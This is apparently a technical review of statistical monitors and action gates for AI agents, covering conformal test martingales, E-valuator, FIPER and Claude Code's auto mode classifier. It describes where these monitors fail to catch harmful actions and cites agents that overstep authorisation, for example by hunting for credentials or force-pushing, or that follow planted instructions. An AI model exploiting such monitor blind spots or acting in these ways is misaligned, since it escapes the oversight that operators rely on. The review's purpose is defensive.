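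$$M_t = M_{t-1}\, b_t(x_t), \qquad M_0 = 1.$$

The only rule is that the average payoff, given everything seen so far, is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939, then limits the gambler's luck:

$$P(M_t \ge 1/a \text{ for some } t) \le a.$$

To see why, suppose the gambler stops betting as soon as the wealth reaches $1/a$. Stopping early cannot make a fair game favourable, so the expected wealth is still at most 1. If the probability of reaching $1/a$ were greater than $a$, those cases alone would push the expected wealth above 1. A test that raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm.

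The office agent illustrates the problem. If we treat the ranks of new actions among 1,000 places as independent, an ordinary action has a 1 in 1,000 chance of taking the most extreme place, so a fair bet on that place pays 1,000 times the stake. A gambler who always stakes 1% of their current wealth multiplies it by 0.99 when the bet loses and by 0.99 + 10 = 10.99 when it wins. After 300 ordinary actions, none of them in the extreme place, the wealth has fallen from 1 to 0.049. If the agent then forwards the firm's invoices to a private account and the action gets the most extreme rank, the wealth rises only to 0.54. An alarm requires a wealth of 100, which would take four such actions in a row.

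Staking everything would catch an extreme action if it came first, because the gambler's wealth would jump to 1,000. But the first ordinary action would bankrupt the gambler, who could then never raise an alarm.

No staking plan avoids the problem. One extreme action can trigger the alarm only if the stake at that moment is at least about 0.1, a tenth of the initial wealth, because 1,000 × 0.1 = 100. A gambler who starts with 1 has enough for ten such bets. More generally, each action on which an extreme rank alone would trigger an alarm uses 0.1 percentage points of a lifetime false-alarm limit of 1%. A detector with that limit can therefore be set to stop a single extreme action during only about ten ordinary actions on average, and the office agent takes 200 a day. The gate avoids this limit only because its 1% applies to each action, which means accepting about two false alarms a day.

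### Conformal test martingales

The gambler needs to know the fair odds without knowing the distribution of scores. A conformal test martingale, an idea that Vovk and colleagues introduced in 2003, gets them from ranks. It ranks each new score among all the scores so far, including those of earlier new actions. Let $u_t$ be the share of those scores below the new one, with ties broken at random. If all the actions are exchangeable, the values $u_1, u_2, \ldots$ are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A common bet is

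$$b_t = 1 + \eta_t\,(u_t - \tfrac12),$$

where $\eta_t$ lies between −2 and 2 and depends only on earlier actions. If recent scores have been high, the gambler picks a positive $\eta_t$ and profits when the next one is high as well.

This bet can at most double the wealth with each action. An alarm at the 5% level needs a wealth of 20, so it takes at least five actions, however extreme they are, and an alarm at the 1% level takes at least seven. Other bets increase the wealth more on extreme ranks, but they lose more on ordinary ones, as the gambler's losses above show.

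Adding new actions to the reference set also makes a change harder to detect over time. Suppose the firm has 999 logged actions, and after a change every new action scores higher than all of them. The first new actions rank near the top. After another 999, the new kind makes up half of the reference set, and a typical new action ranks only about three-quarters of the way up. The average rank keeps falling towards the middle, where the test has nothing to bet on. Shaer, Bar and colleagues (2026), in *Testing For Distribution Shifts with Conditional Conformal Test Martingales*, call this test-time contamination. It is worst when the change comes early, because the reference set then contains few ordinary actions. If there is no log and the agent behaves badly from its first action, its actions may be exchangeable with each other, which leaves the test no change to detect.

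### Repairs with a fixed reference set

The obvious remedy, ranking new actions only against the original log, breaks the false-alarm bound because every log is slightly unrepresentative. With a log of 999 actions, the average rank of ordinary new actions typically differs from the middle by about 0.9 percentage points, and a gambler who learns the direction can profit from the difference even though nothing has changed. With the best constant bet, the gambler's wealth would reach 20 after roughly 6,000 ordinary actions, or a month of the office agent's work.

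Shaer and colleagues tax each bet to cancel this unearned profit. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the log, the log's cumulative distribution is within

$$\epsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the true one everywhere. Their conditional conformal test martingale subtracts $|\eta_t|\,\epsilon$ from each payoff (and rescales the result), so the gambler profits only if the average rank moves away from the middle by more than $\epsilon$.

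The tax makes small changes undetectable. For 999 actions and $\delta = 10\%$, $\epsilon$ is 3.9 percentage points. If a share $x$ of the agent's actions moved to the top of the ranking and the rest stayed as before, the average rank would rise by $x/2$. The gambler could expect a profit only if this rise exceeded $\epsilon$, so the office agent would have to take more than 15 extreme actions every day. In tests on corrupted photographs, the method beat the standard martingale once the reference set contained at least 500 images, but with 100 the tax was too large.

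The bound also excludes an unlucky share $\delta$ of logs from its 5% false-alarm limit. With $\delta = 10\%$, an operator who doesn't know whether their log is one of these has a published guarantee that the false-alarm rate is at most 14.5%.

Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, avoid the tax by working out the exact odds. The $n$ logged scores divide the number line into $n+1$ slots. If nothing has changed and $k$ of the first $t-1$ new scores have landed in a particular slot, the next one lands there with probability

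$$\frac{1+k}{n+t}.$$

Each score that lands in the top slot makes the next more likely to land there too. The formula accounts for this dependence, which caused problems for the online rules. Bets at these odds are fair when averaged over all possible logs, so the 5% limit holds without an error band.

In nine simulated settings with 1,000 reference scores, their method needed 10–23% fewer observations than the conditional martingale to detect 80% of changes. The advantage was much larger with small reference sets. The table shows how many corrupted images each method needed to detect 80% of changes at a 5% lifetime false-alarm limit. These changes are easy to detect because all the images in the stream had the most severe grade of corruption.

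| Reference images | Predictive rank | Standard conformal | Conditional conformal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 28 | 176 | not within 5,000 |
| 30 | 23 | 61 | 3,757 |
| 50 | 20 | 40 | 94 |

These methods all bet on the average rank, so they miss changes that leave the average the same. If an agent's scores become more spread out in both directions, the high and low ranks cancel out. In three simulated changes of this type, all the methods in the table detected almost nothing in 1,000 observations, while a version that bets on the rank's distance from the middle detected nearly every case. The firm can split its initial wealth equally between the two bets and still have at least half the wealth that the better bet would have produced alone.

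Kuang and Xia also prove that a small log limits detection no matter how long monitoring continues. With an endless stream, the firm would eventually learn the new distribution exactly, but it would still have to judge whether its log came from a different distribution. Suppose the scores of bank transfers follow a normal distribution whose mean shifts by a tenth of a standard deviation. With 200 logged transfers and a 5% lifetime limit, no method that is valid for every distribution can detect this shift with probability above 41%.

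### Changes that come late

Most deployments run normally for a long time before anything changes, and a gambler may lose much of the initial wealth in the meantime. Shaer and colleagues reduce these losses by skipping small bets. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) measured the remaining delay. When the mean of normal scores rose by one standard deviation, the conditional martingale took a median of 24 observations to detect an immediate change but 216 to detect one that came after 4,000 ordinary observations. The office agent takes just over a day to produce 216 observations.

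Their solution divides the initial wealth among many gamblers, each of whom starts betting at a different time and holds cash until then. The shares add up to 1, so Ville's inequality still applies to the total. The gambler who starts just after the change has lost nothing, and only has to make up for a small initial share. In the same simulation, after 4,000 ordinary observations, the new method detected 90% of changes within 72 observations, compared with 245 for the conditional martingale. With 1,000 reference images and after 8,000 clean photographs, the new method's median delay was 51, compared with 245 for the conditional martingale.

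Liu and colleagues show that with a lifetime limit on false alarms, the worst-case delay must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the time before the change, even for a detector that knows the distributions before and after it. Restarting also doesn't make a single unusual action detectable. In the earlier example, the gambler who starts at action 301 would receive about 0.00007 of the initial wealth, and staking all of it on the extreme place would return only 0.07 of the initial wealth.

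Bhattacharyya and Ramdas use restarts with a growing reference set. They prove that the standard conformal martingale's detection delay can grow in proportion to the time before the change, whereas their method's delay grows with the logarithm of that time. In one simulation, their method was about 350 times faster at detecting the changes that occurred latest. This result overstates their method's advantage, because both methods used a fixed, very aggressive bet that typically loses about 65% of the wealth on each ordinary observation, and only the standard method carries all those losses forward.

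They also offer a looser guarantee, which sets a minimum for the average run length, the expected number of ordinary actions before a false alarm. If that minimum is 10,000, the office agent's monitor would raise a false alarm at most about once every 50 days on average. Such a monitor is certain to raise a false alarm eventually. The average can also be high even when early false alarms are common, but the restarted method limits the chance of one in the first 200 actions to 2%. This guarantee may suit a firm that recalibrates every few months anyway, and the detection delay no longer has to grow with the age of the deployment.

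### Harmless and harmful changes

A change in the stream may be harmless, as with the foreign suppliers. An alarm would then correctly reject the null hypothesis but be of little use to the firm. Detectors can also miss harmful changes. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021), Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated a change that cut a classifier's accuracy by more than 10%. Only a small fraction of the conformal test martingales in their 50 runs detected it, even when the change came after a normal period.

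Some methods separate the kinds of change. Vovk's *Testing for concept shift online* (2020) splits a martingale into a product of two, one that reacts to changes in how often each label occurs and one that reacts to changes in what the examples with a given label look like. (Vovk calls the latter concept shift, whereas Hodge and colleagues use the term for a change in the correct label for a given input.)

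*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) weights the examples instead. In a weighted rank, a logged example counts for more if examples like it have become more common. If foreign invoices rise from 2% of the total to 10%, the few in the log would count for more, and the ranks would look ordinary again. The monitor can therefore adapt to mild changes in the inputs and raise an alarm only for changes that weighting cannot correct. It diagnoses these as either a change in the correct labels or inputs too far from anything in the reference data. If the log contains no foreign invoices, for example, the monitor has no examples of them to reweight.

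The most direct approach is to bet on the harm. Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, let $z_t$ be a loss between 0 and 1 that becomes known after each decision. Their null hypothesis is that the expected loss, given everything so far, never exceeds a limit $r$. The wealth is

$$M_t = \prod_{i=1}^{t} \bigl(1 + \lambda_i\,(z_i - r)\bigr),$$

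where $\lambda_i \ge 0$ is the size of the bet, chosen before the loss is known and small enough to keep the wealth from going negative. The bound requires neither exchangeability nor a reference log, and a change that causes no extra loss leaves the null hypothesis true. In return, somebody has to determine the loss after every decision.

The null hypothesis can also concern the agent's surroundings. Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models*, start from a model that gives a range of probabilities for what happens after each action. In their example, an agent on a line moves in the intended direction with a probability between 65% and 85%. A bet that pays 1.1 for a successful move to the right and 0.4 for a failed one is fair, because its average payoff is at most 0.995 anywhere in that range. If a wind raises the success rate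 to 95%, the average payoff becomes 1.065 and the wealth tends to grow. The 1% or 5% limit applies to a whole run, however the agent chooses its actions, because the model only describes how the environment responds. A monitor of this type could notice that a delete tool has started to erase files instead of moving them to a recycle bin, though only after it has erased some. (Sadhuka and colleagues' detector also uses a martingale, but bets on a verifier's scores within one run.)

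### Telling the firm when to recalibrate

A stream monitor is most useful alongside a gate, as a warning that the gate's calibration no longer holds. The loss-based version works well for this if a reviewer checks every alarm, because the loss can then be 1 for a false alarm and 0 otherwise.

The limit should be somewhat above the gate's nominal 1%, since an unlucky log can produce a true rate of 1.5% or more even when nothing has changed. Suppose the firm sets the limit at 2%, and each bet triples the wealth after a false alarm and reduces it by about 4% after any other action. If new suppliers then push the false-alarm rate to 6%, or twelve a day, the wealth would typically grow from 1 to 100 in about 170 actions, less than a day's work. As long as the rate stays at or below 2% at every step, the chance that the monitor ever sends a needless warning is at most 1%. A burst of related false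 alarms, such as five odd edits to the same file, could also trigger a warning.

After a warning, the firm has to build a new log. For a 1% threshold, the office agent needs between 0.5 and 1.5 days to produce the smallest usable log, depending on the guarantee the firm wants. Until the log is ready, the firm could escalate payments and outgoing mail by rule.

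## Monitors that follow an agent's run step by step

Stream monitors can warn a firm that its log is out of date, but they may need a day's worth of actions to do so, and a single run usually ends much sooner. A gate that judges each action separately with a 1% false-alarm rate interrupts about 40% of 50-action runs in which nothing is wrong. Some monitors for agents avoid this by checking every step but limiting the chance of raising any alarm during a run that would have gone well.

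E-valuator (Sadhuka and colleagues, December 2025, revised May 2026) tests a language-model agent's run step by step. Its null hypothesis is that the run will end in a correct final output.

### From scores to evidence

E-valuator starts with a verifier, a model that scores the run after each step. The verifier can be a language model that estimates the agent's chance of success or a process-reward model trained to judge individual reasoning steps. E-valuator uses only the scores $S_1, \ldots, S_t$, so it works even when the verifier and agent are closed.

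Stopping every run whose estimated chance of success is below 1% does not limit false alarms to 1% of successful runs, even if the estimates are accurate. In an example from Sadhuka and colleagues, scaled here to 10,000 runs, the verifier gives 9,900 runs a 0.5% chance of success and the other 100 a 50% chance. About 50 runs succeed in each group. The 1% rule stops the whole first group, which contains about half of the successful runs.

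E-valuator instead compares how likely the scores are in failed and successful runs:

$$M_t = \frac{p_0(S_1,\ldots,S_t)}{p_1(S_1,\ldots,S_t)}.$$

Here $p_1$ is the density of the scores among successful runs and $p_0$ is their density among failed runs. If $M_t$ is 6, the scores so far are six times as likely in a run that fails as in one that succeeds. For successful runs, $M_t$ is a test martingale, so it does not grow on average. For failed runs, the logarithm of $M_t$ is on average at least as high as that of any other valid measure of evidence based on the same scores.

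Nobody knows the two densities, so E-valuator estimates their ratio from labelled runs. By Bayes' rule,

$$M_t = \frac{1-g_t}{g_t}\cdot\frac{\pi}{1-\pi},$$

where $g_t$ is the probability of success given the scores so far and $\pi$ is the share of all runs that succeed. A separate classifier for each step, usually a simple logistic regression, estimates $g_t$. Suppose 60% of runs succeed, but the classifier gives the current run only a 20% chance. The first factor is then 4, the second is 1.5, and $M_t$ is 6. The second factor corrects for the agent's overall success rate, so a run with uninformative scores gets a value of 1 even if the agent usually fails.

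If the ratio were known exactly, Ville's inequality would give a valid threshold without more data. But E-valuator estimates the ratio, and an estimated ratio can grow on average even in successful runs, so E-valuator sets its threshold from a second set of labelled runs.

### One threshold for the whole run

For each successful run in this second set, E-valuator records the largest value that $M_t$ reached at any step. It then picks one of these maxima as the threshold $c$. A new successful run causes a false alarm only if its own maximum exceeds $c$, so the problem reduces to ranking one number per run. The guarantee is

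$$P_{\text{cal}}\bigl(P(M_t > c \text{ for some } t \mid \text{success}) \le a\bigr) \ge 1-d.$$

With probability at least $1-d$ over the draw of the calibration runs, the chance of any alarm in a new successful run is at most $a$, however long the run is. Averaged over calibration sets, this chance is at most $a+d$. By default, E-valuator splits the operator's overall limit between $a$ and $d$, so a 5% limit becomes $a = 4.5\%$ and $d = 0.5\%$.

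E-valuator counts each run as one example, so actions within a run can depend on each other in any way. This solves one of the office agent's problems, which was that its 999 logged actions came from 40 runs and were not independent. The runs still have to be independent of each other and come from the same distribution as future runs.

However, 40 runs are very few. The table shows how many successful runs E-valuator needs to set a threshold that can ever trigger an alarm. The last column shows how many the simpler conformal ranking would need to limit only the average rate.

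| Limit on false alarms per run | Successful runs, E-valuator's default | Successful runs, average limit only |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 8 | 2 |
| 20% | 20 | 4 |
| 10% | 49 | 9 |
| 5% | 116 | 19 |
| 1% | 765 | 99 |

By default, E-valuator uses half of the labelled runs to train the classifiers, which need some failed runs as well as successful ones. That leaves at most 20 successful runs from the office agent's 40 for setting the threshold, and 20 would be enough for a 20% limit. With too few successes, the threshold becomes infinite and the monitor never raises an alarm, according to the documentation of Sadhuka and colleagues' software package.

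The default also keeps the false-alarm rate lower than the operator asked for. With 200 successful runs and a 5% limit, E-valuator uses the second-highest maximum as its threshold, and a new successful run exceeds it with probability 2/201, or about 1%. An operator who cares only about the average false-alarm rate could use the tenth-highest maximum and catch more failures.

### Results on six datasets

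Sadhuka and colleagues tested E-valuator on two agents that call tools, Aviary and OctoTools, and on Claude Sonnet 4, which reasons in steps without tools. Three of the six datasets contain mathematics problems, and the other three contain questions on medicine or other subjects. In the main experiments, the researchers used 20% of the runs for calibration and 80% for testing, and repeated the random split 50 times. E-valuator's false-alarm rate stayed within the limit on all six datasets.

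The table shows the results for Aviary on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several articles, with the limit at 40%.

| Method | False-alarm rate | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verifier, alarm if the score drops below 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| Density ratio with a randomized form of Ville's threshold | 0.41 | 0.84 |
| E-valuator | 0.31 | 0.78 |
| Verifier score with a run-level threshold | 0.12 | 0.36 |

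The last two methods have the same guarantee, but their actual false-alarm rates differ, so the gap in power overstates the benefit of the density ratio. The thresholded verifier's false-alarm rate was less than a third of the 40% allowed, possibly because the verifier, Claude Haiku 3.5, wrote its probabilities as text. If many runs share the same lowest score, no threshold can separate them.

A 40% limit is also far looser than most firms would accept. If the largest value of $\log M_t$ is normally distributed with the same spread in successful and failed runs, the HotpotQA result implies that E-valuator's power is about 35% at a false-alarm rate of 5%, and about 15% at 1%. The true figures could be quite different, because the tails may not be normal.

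Power depends heavily on the verifier, and the verifiers in these experiments had AUROCs of 0.59 to 0.70. Results for customer-service agents are no better. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) cites a study of runs that only appear to succeed, in which no combination of five judge models and five prompting strategies exceeded 0.65 on the benchmark τ²-bench.

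E-valuator can also save computation by ending failing runs early. On the MATH dataset with a 30% limit, it detected failures after 5.5 steps on average, compared with at least 6.8 for the other methods. In one setting it kept 86% of the agent's original accuracy while using 84% of the tokens. However, many of the MATH alarms came after the first step. These alarms may mostly identify problems that are too hard for the agent, which helps save tokens but gives little information about whether a particular action is dangerous.

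### E-valuator and the five requirements

E-valuator clearly meets the requirement for a stated false-alarm bound. It also largely meets the requirement to work without retraining, since the agent and verifier stay fixed and fitting the classifiers takes less than a minute on a laptop. But the calibration runs have to resemble future runs, so a new kind of task requires new runs, each labelled as a success or a failure. Labelling is easy for a mathematics problem with a known answer but harder for an office task, where a fraudulent payment may look like a success for weeks.

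The bound also holds despite the agent's own behaviour within a run, at least up to the first alarm. Before that alarm, the monitor has not intervened, so the run unfolds as it would without one. If the agent continues after an alarm, the guarantee does not limit the number of later alarms.

E-valuator only partly meets the requirement to judge a single action. It can raise an alarm at any step, but the alarm concerns the whole run. If three failed searches bring $M_t$ close to the threshold and the office agent then opens a harmless file, a slight drop in the score at that step triggers the alarm. An agent may also do something harmful in a run that still succeeds. The null hypothesis is then true, so an alarm counts as false.

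*Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) describes such a case. A customer-service agent looked up a suspended phone line and its contract end date, and later wrongly resumed the line based on a premise that the lookup had shown to be false. The benchmark still gave the run a perfect score of 1.0. A separate check flagged 117 runs for unsupported claims or actions, and 71 of them had passed the benchmark's own test. If such runs enter E-valuator's calibration set as successes and the verifier scores them badly, they raise the threshold and make similar actions harder to catch.

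E-valuator also does not test for novelty. A new kind of action causes an alarm only if it makes the verifier's scores look like those of a failed run. E-valuator can therefore let an agent pay a legitimate new supplier without a false alarm, but it can miss an agent that completes its task and also forwards the invoices to a private account.

As published, E-valuator fails outright on deciding before execution, because its scores use each action's result.

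### Scoring an action before it runs

The timing is easy to change in principle. The verifier could score the history and the proposed action without the result:

$$S'_t = v(o_0, a_1, o_1, \ldots, o_{t-1}, a_t).$$

Sadhuka and colleagues' threshold procedure works for any sequence of scores, so the guarantee would still hold if the firm rescored its calibration runs in the same way, refit the classifiers and computed a new threshold. It could not reuse the old threshold, because scores computed without results may be distributed differently.

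The change would probably reduce power. If the agent searches for a supplier and finds nothing, a score computed before the search can't use the empty result as evidence of trouble. A firm could compute a score both before and after each action and take the largest evidence value over all the scores. Each run would still count as one example, so the same false-alarm limit would cover both kinds of alarm. An alarm before an action could stop that action, and an alarm after it could stop the next one. However, every action would have to wait for the verifier.

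For the tool-calling agents, Sadhuka and colleagues describe giving the verifier the original problem and a list of the tool calls with their arguments. A gate has all of this before a call runs, so a similar verifier might lose little accuracy by running at that point, but nobody has reported error rates for that version.

Scoring a run earlier still leaves the problem of finding the step where it goes wrong. *AgentForesight* (2026) presents a model that audits teams of agents as they work and tries to identify that step. It raised false alarms in 4 of 169 safe runs (2.4%), but this is a measured rate without a guarantee, and 169 runs are too few to rule out a true rate of 5%. Three of the four false alarms came on mathematics problems in which the checking agent reported a mistake and then corrected itself. In 28 unsafe runs, the model raised its alarm at the wrong step, and 21 of these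 alarms were off by one step. An error that small matters little to someone investigating a run afterwards, but if a gate's alarm comes one step late, a transfer may already have gone through.

### Simpler thresholds for unsafe text

In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) questioned whether a monitor needs density ratios. Their null hypothesis is that a model's complete output is safe, meaning correct in some experiments and harmless in others. Their monitor raises an alarm the first time a verifier's score falls below a fixed threshold.

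They set the threshold in two ways. The first limits the false-alarm rate on average and amounts to a conformal p-value for the lowest score in each output. The second adds a margin so that the limit holds with high probability for the particular calibration set, which makes it similar to the thresholded verifier that did badly on HotpotQA.

The researchers compared both methods with two versions of E-valuator on three datasets:

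- On MATH, Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 90% of the problems and the much weaker Mistral-7B solved 26%. A process-reward model scored each step.
- The Anthropic Red Teaming data consists of conversations in which people tried to get harmful answers from a model. Llama Guard, a general safety classifier, scored each turn.
- FineHarm consists of single exchanges. Its verifier had special training to recognise harmful text as it appears, word by word.

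All the monitors stayed within their false-alarm limits except the version of E-valuator that relies on Ville's inequality, which exceeded limits of 5% and 10% with Mistral-7B. On MATH, the simple threshold with a margin had about the same power as the calibrated version of E-valuator. E-valuator had the highest power on the red-teaming conversations, and the simple thresholds had the highest on FineHarm.

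These results favour simple thresholds more than those of Sadhuka and colleagues, who found that a thresholded verifier had lower power on MATH as well. The two studies used different process-reward models, and the density ratio may add less when the verifier is better. The results also differ on speed. Schirmer and colleagues found that simple thresholds raised alarms earlier, after about half of the solution on MATH. But they averaged the delay only over the failures that each monitor caught, so a monitor that also catches hard cases near the end looks slower.

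Power depended more on the choice of verifier than on the threshold. It came close to 100% on FineHarm but stayed below 80% on the red-teaming data. In another test on MATH, the researchers replaced the process-reward model with Mistral's own token probabilities, which take almost no extra computation to obtain. At a false-alarm limit of about 30%, power fell from over 90% to around 50%.

The same method can limit misses if the operator calibrates it on unsafe outputs. This worked on MATH, but a low limit on misses led to many false alarms. Schirmer and colleagues state that E-valuator offers no way to limit misses, whereas Sadhuka and colleagues suggest swapping the two hypotheses, so that the monitor assumes a run will fail until the scores show otherwise.

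*Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops* (2026) uses a null hypothesis of this kind, that the generator's proposal in each round is incorrect. The procedure accepts a proposal only when an e-value gives enough evidence against this hypothesis, and it limits the expected share of accepted proposals that are wrong. A gate built this way would hold every action until it had evidence that the action was correct, so it would limit harmful approvals but not unnecessary interruptions.

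Schirmer and colleagues ran their safety experiments only on text, using models without tools. An alarm could stop a harmful answer partway through, but the experiments didn't test whether it could stop a harmful action.

### FIPER and the robot's next move

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) introduces FIPER, a system that monitors robots that learned tasks from human demonstrations. FIPER combines an out-of-distribution score with a score for the robot's next actions. Its null hypothesis is narrower than E-valuator's because the run must both succeed and come from the same distribution as the successful calibration runs. FIPER needs no examples of failure.

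The first score measures how unfamiliar the robot's observations are. The developers create a neural network with random, fixed weights and train a second network to reproduce its outputs on observations from successful runs. The score is the size of the difference between the two networks' outputs, which tends to be larger for observations unlike those in the training data.

The second score measures how uncertain the robot is about its next move. The robot plans several moves at a time, executes the first few and then plans again. At each planning step, FIPER samples between 30 and 256 possible plans, sorts the planned positions into bins and computes their entropy. If half of the plans go left around an obstacle and half go right, they fall into two bins and the entropy is one bit. If the plans are spread evenly over 16 bins, the entropy is four bits. Variance could confuse these cases,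 because it can also be high when the plans split between two routes that are far apart.

FIPER adds up each of its two scores over a short window of recent steps and raises an alarm only when both sums exceed their thresholds. Römer and colleagues tested it on three simulated tasks, using 50 successful calibration runs for each. They also tested it on two real tasks, folding a rope into a pretzel shape and pushing a chair under a table, using 10 successful calibration runs for each. They compared three kinds of threshold and averaged the results over nominal false-alarm limits from 1% to 10%.

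| Threshold | Failed runs caught | Successful runs flagged | Proven limit per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, from each run's largest score | 59% | 13% | yes |
| Band around the average score at each step | 72% | 16% | yes |
| Set separately for each time step | 92% | 35% | no |

The main reported result, a 92% detection rate, comes from the last row. That threshold limits the chance of a false alarm at each time step, so the chance of at least one false alarm grows over the run, as it does for a gate that judges every action separately.

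The other two thresholds also flagged more successful runs than their nominal limits, but this does not contradict the proof. About 70% of the test runs took place under deliberately changed conditions, and the guarantee doesn't cover successful runs under those conditions. The researchers also trained the first score on the calibration runs, although the proof requires separate data. With only ten calibration runs, a constant threshold can't guarantee a limit below 1/11, or 9.1%.

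Requiring both scores to be high reduces false alarms from harmless novelty, but it also misses more failures. With the band threshold, this rule flagged 16% of successful runs and caught 72% of failures, while an alarm on either score alone would have flagged 82% of successful runs and caught 98% of failures.

FIPER also suits a gate because its scores at each step use the current observation and the planned actions but not their results, so an alarm could stop the robot before its next move. A software version could sample the office agent's next tool call several times and measure how much the proposed calls differ. An email from a legitimate new supplier might be unfamiliar, but the agent would probably propose the same payment each time, so the gate would allow it. The same rule would miss many attacks. If the agent follows a planted instruction to send money to a thief, all the sampled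 calls may pay the thief's account, and the low entropy would prevent an alarm however unusual the email was.

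## Gates on single actions: measured and certified error rates

A gate's measured error rate describes a past sample, while a certified rate bounds future errors under stated assumptions. For example, 40 false alarms on 10,000 harmless calls is a measured rate of 0.4%. If those calls were independent draws from the calls the gate will face next, the same count would also show with 95% confidence that the true false-alarm rate is at most 0.52%.

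Claude Code's auto mode runs in production, and its error rates have been measured. The gates with certified error rates are research systems, and most of them bound something other than the false-alarm rate.

### How auto mode judges a call

Auto mode runs three kinds of calls without consulting its classifier: calls to allowlisted tools, calls that the user's own rules allow, and file edits inside the project. The classifier judges all other calls in up to two stages. In the first stage, a language model outputs a single token, yes to block or no to allow, and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. Calls that it allows run immediately. If it blocks a call, the model rereads the same material and reasons in writing before making the final decision. Most calls never reach this slower second stage.

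The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own prose so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to allow an action. It also removes the results of earlier calls, because they can contain planted instructions. A separate probe scans those results before the agent reads them. In tests, adding the prose and the results made the classifier miss more dangerous actions. A version that read only the tool calls missed the fewest, but it blocked actions the user had clearly asked for.

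Removing the results prevents the gate from detecting some of the agent's errors. If the office agent's gate worked this way, it would receive the user's request and the proposed transfer but not the invoice, so it couldn't detect that the agent had misread the amount.

### Auto mode's error rates

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of calls. The second set contains "overeager" actions from real sessions, in which the agent tried to help but went beyond what the user had authorised. For example, an agent that hits a login error might search configuration files for other credentials.

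| Test set | Error | After the first stage | After both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by company employees | False alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage reviews only blocked calls, so it can lower the false-alarm rate but can't catch anything the first stage missed. It removed about 95% of the false alarms, along with about 11% of the correct alarms on overeager actions.

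The 0.4% false-alarm rate on that traffic has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.3% to 0.5%, or somewhat wider if false alarms tend to cluster within sessions. At a rate of 0.4%, the chance of at least one false alarm over 50 checked calls is 18%. This is tolerable because a blocked agent usually finds another way to proceed, so a false alarm typically leads to one retry.

The 17% is much less certain. It corresponds to 9 misses in 52 cases, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 9% to 30%. (The first-stage figure of 6.6% isn't a whole number of cases out of 52, so it may be an average over repeated runs.) The interval also doesn't account for how the cases were selected. An action entered this set only if an employee denied it or somebody flagged it afterwards, so the set excludes dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for a classifier to catch.

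In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. In one case, a user asked the agent to clean up a pull request (a proposed set of code changes), and the classifier treated this as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the stored history. Rewording the prompt to fix the problem did more harm than good.

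### Auto mode compared with human reviewers

A 17% miss rate may be higher or lower than that of human reviewers, depending on how carefully they review. The August 2026 study with 1,053 paid testers replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked 143 of these commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Auto mode blocked 800 that the testers let through, the testers blocked 6 that auto mode let through, and 110 got past both. The testers' block rate changed as sessions grew longer, but auto mode's stayed flat.

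These testers weren't working on their own code and had little to lose, so people protecting their own systems might do better. Data from ordinary use suggest that many users don't review prompts closely. Users approved 93% of permission prompts according to Anthropic's earlier post, and 97% according to its August post. A high approval rate alone is weak evidence, since most commands are harmless, but Anthropic also found that users reject 39% of the plans the agent shows them. By June 2026, nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule that approves some shell commands in advance, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off.

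The company also reviewed real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and a language model did the grading.

Apollo Research, one of two outside firms that tested auto mode against attacks, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding runs. The classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after its developers gave it more context, such as whether a code repository is public. On attacks the developers had never seen, the improved classifier caught about half of those the original had missed, but missed about 2% of those the original had caught.

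Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios with planted instructions ten times each, and none of the attacks succeeded against the three Claude models tested in auto mode. Because the 720 attempts repeat 72 scenarios, attacks could still succeed in up to about 4% of similar scenarios. The result is also weak evidence of the gate's effect, since only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with permission checks off. The effect of a gate is clearer in OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, where automatic review mode reduced the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol from 19% to 5.8%. Anthropic commissioned this comparison, and the attacks had been optimised against an older Claude model.

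At Gusto, a payroll company, about 10% of sessions since mid-May included a denial. False alarms alone could produce that rate, although Anthropic presents it as evidence that the gate is useful. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4% per call, about 10% of sessions with 26 checked calls would include a denial even if no action were dangerous.

In October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps, and noted that the published data apply only to Claude Code. A certified error rate would have the same limitation, because a bound calibrated on coding calls wouldn't cover payments and email.

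### Why auto mode is not an out-of-distribution detector

Auto mode has no reference distribution. It checks each call against written rules about harm and against what the user authorised, so it can allow a new kind of action and block a habitual one. This is probably the right design for its purpose. The test without the user's messages suggests that a gate that reads only tool calls would block many legitimate requests, and a detector built from a log of tool calls would have the same weakness.

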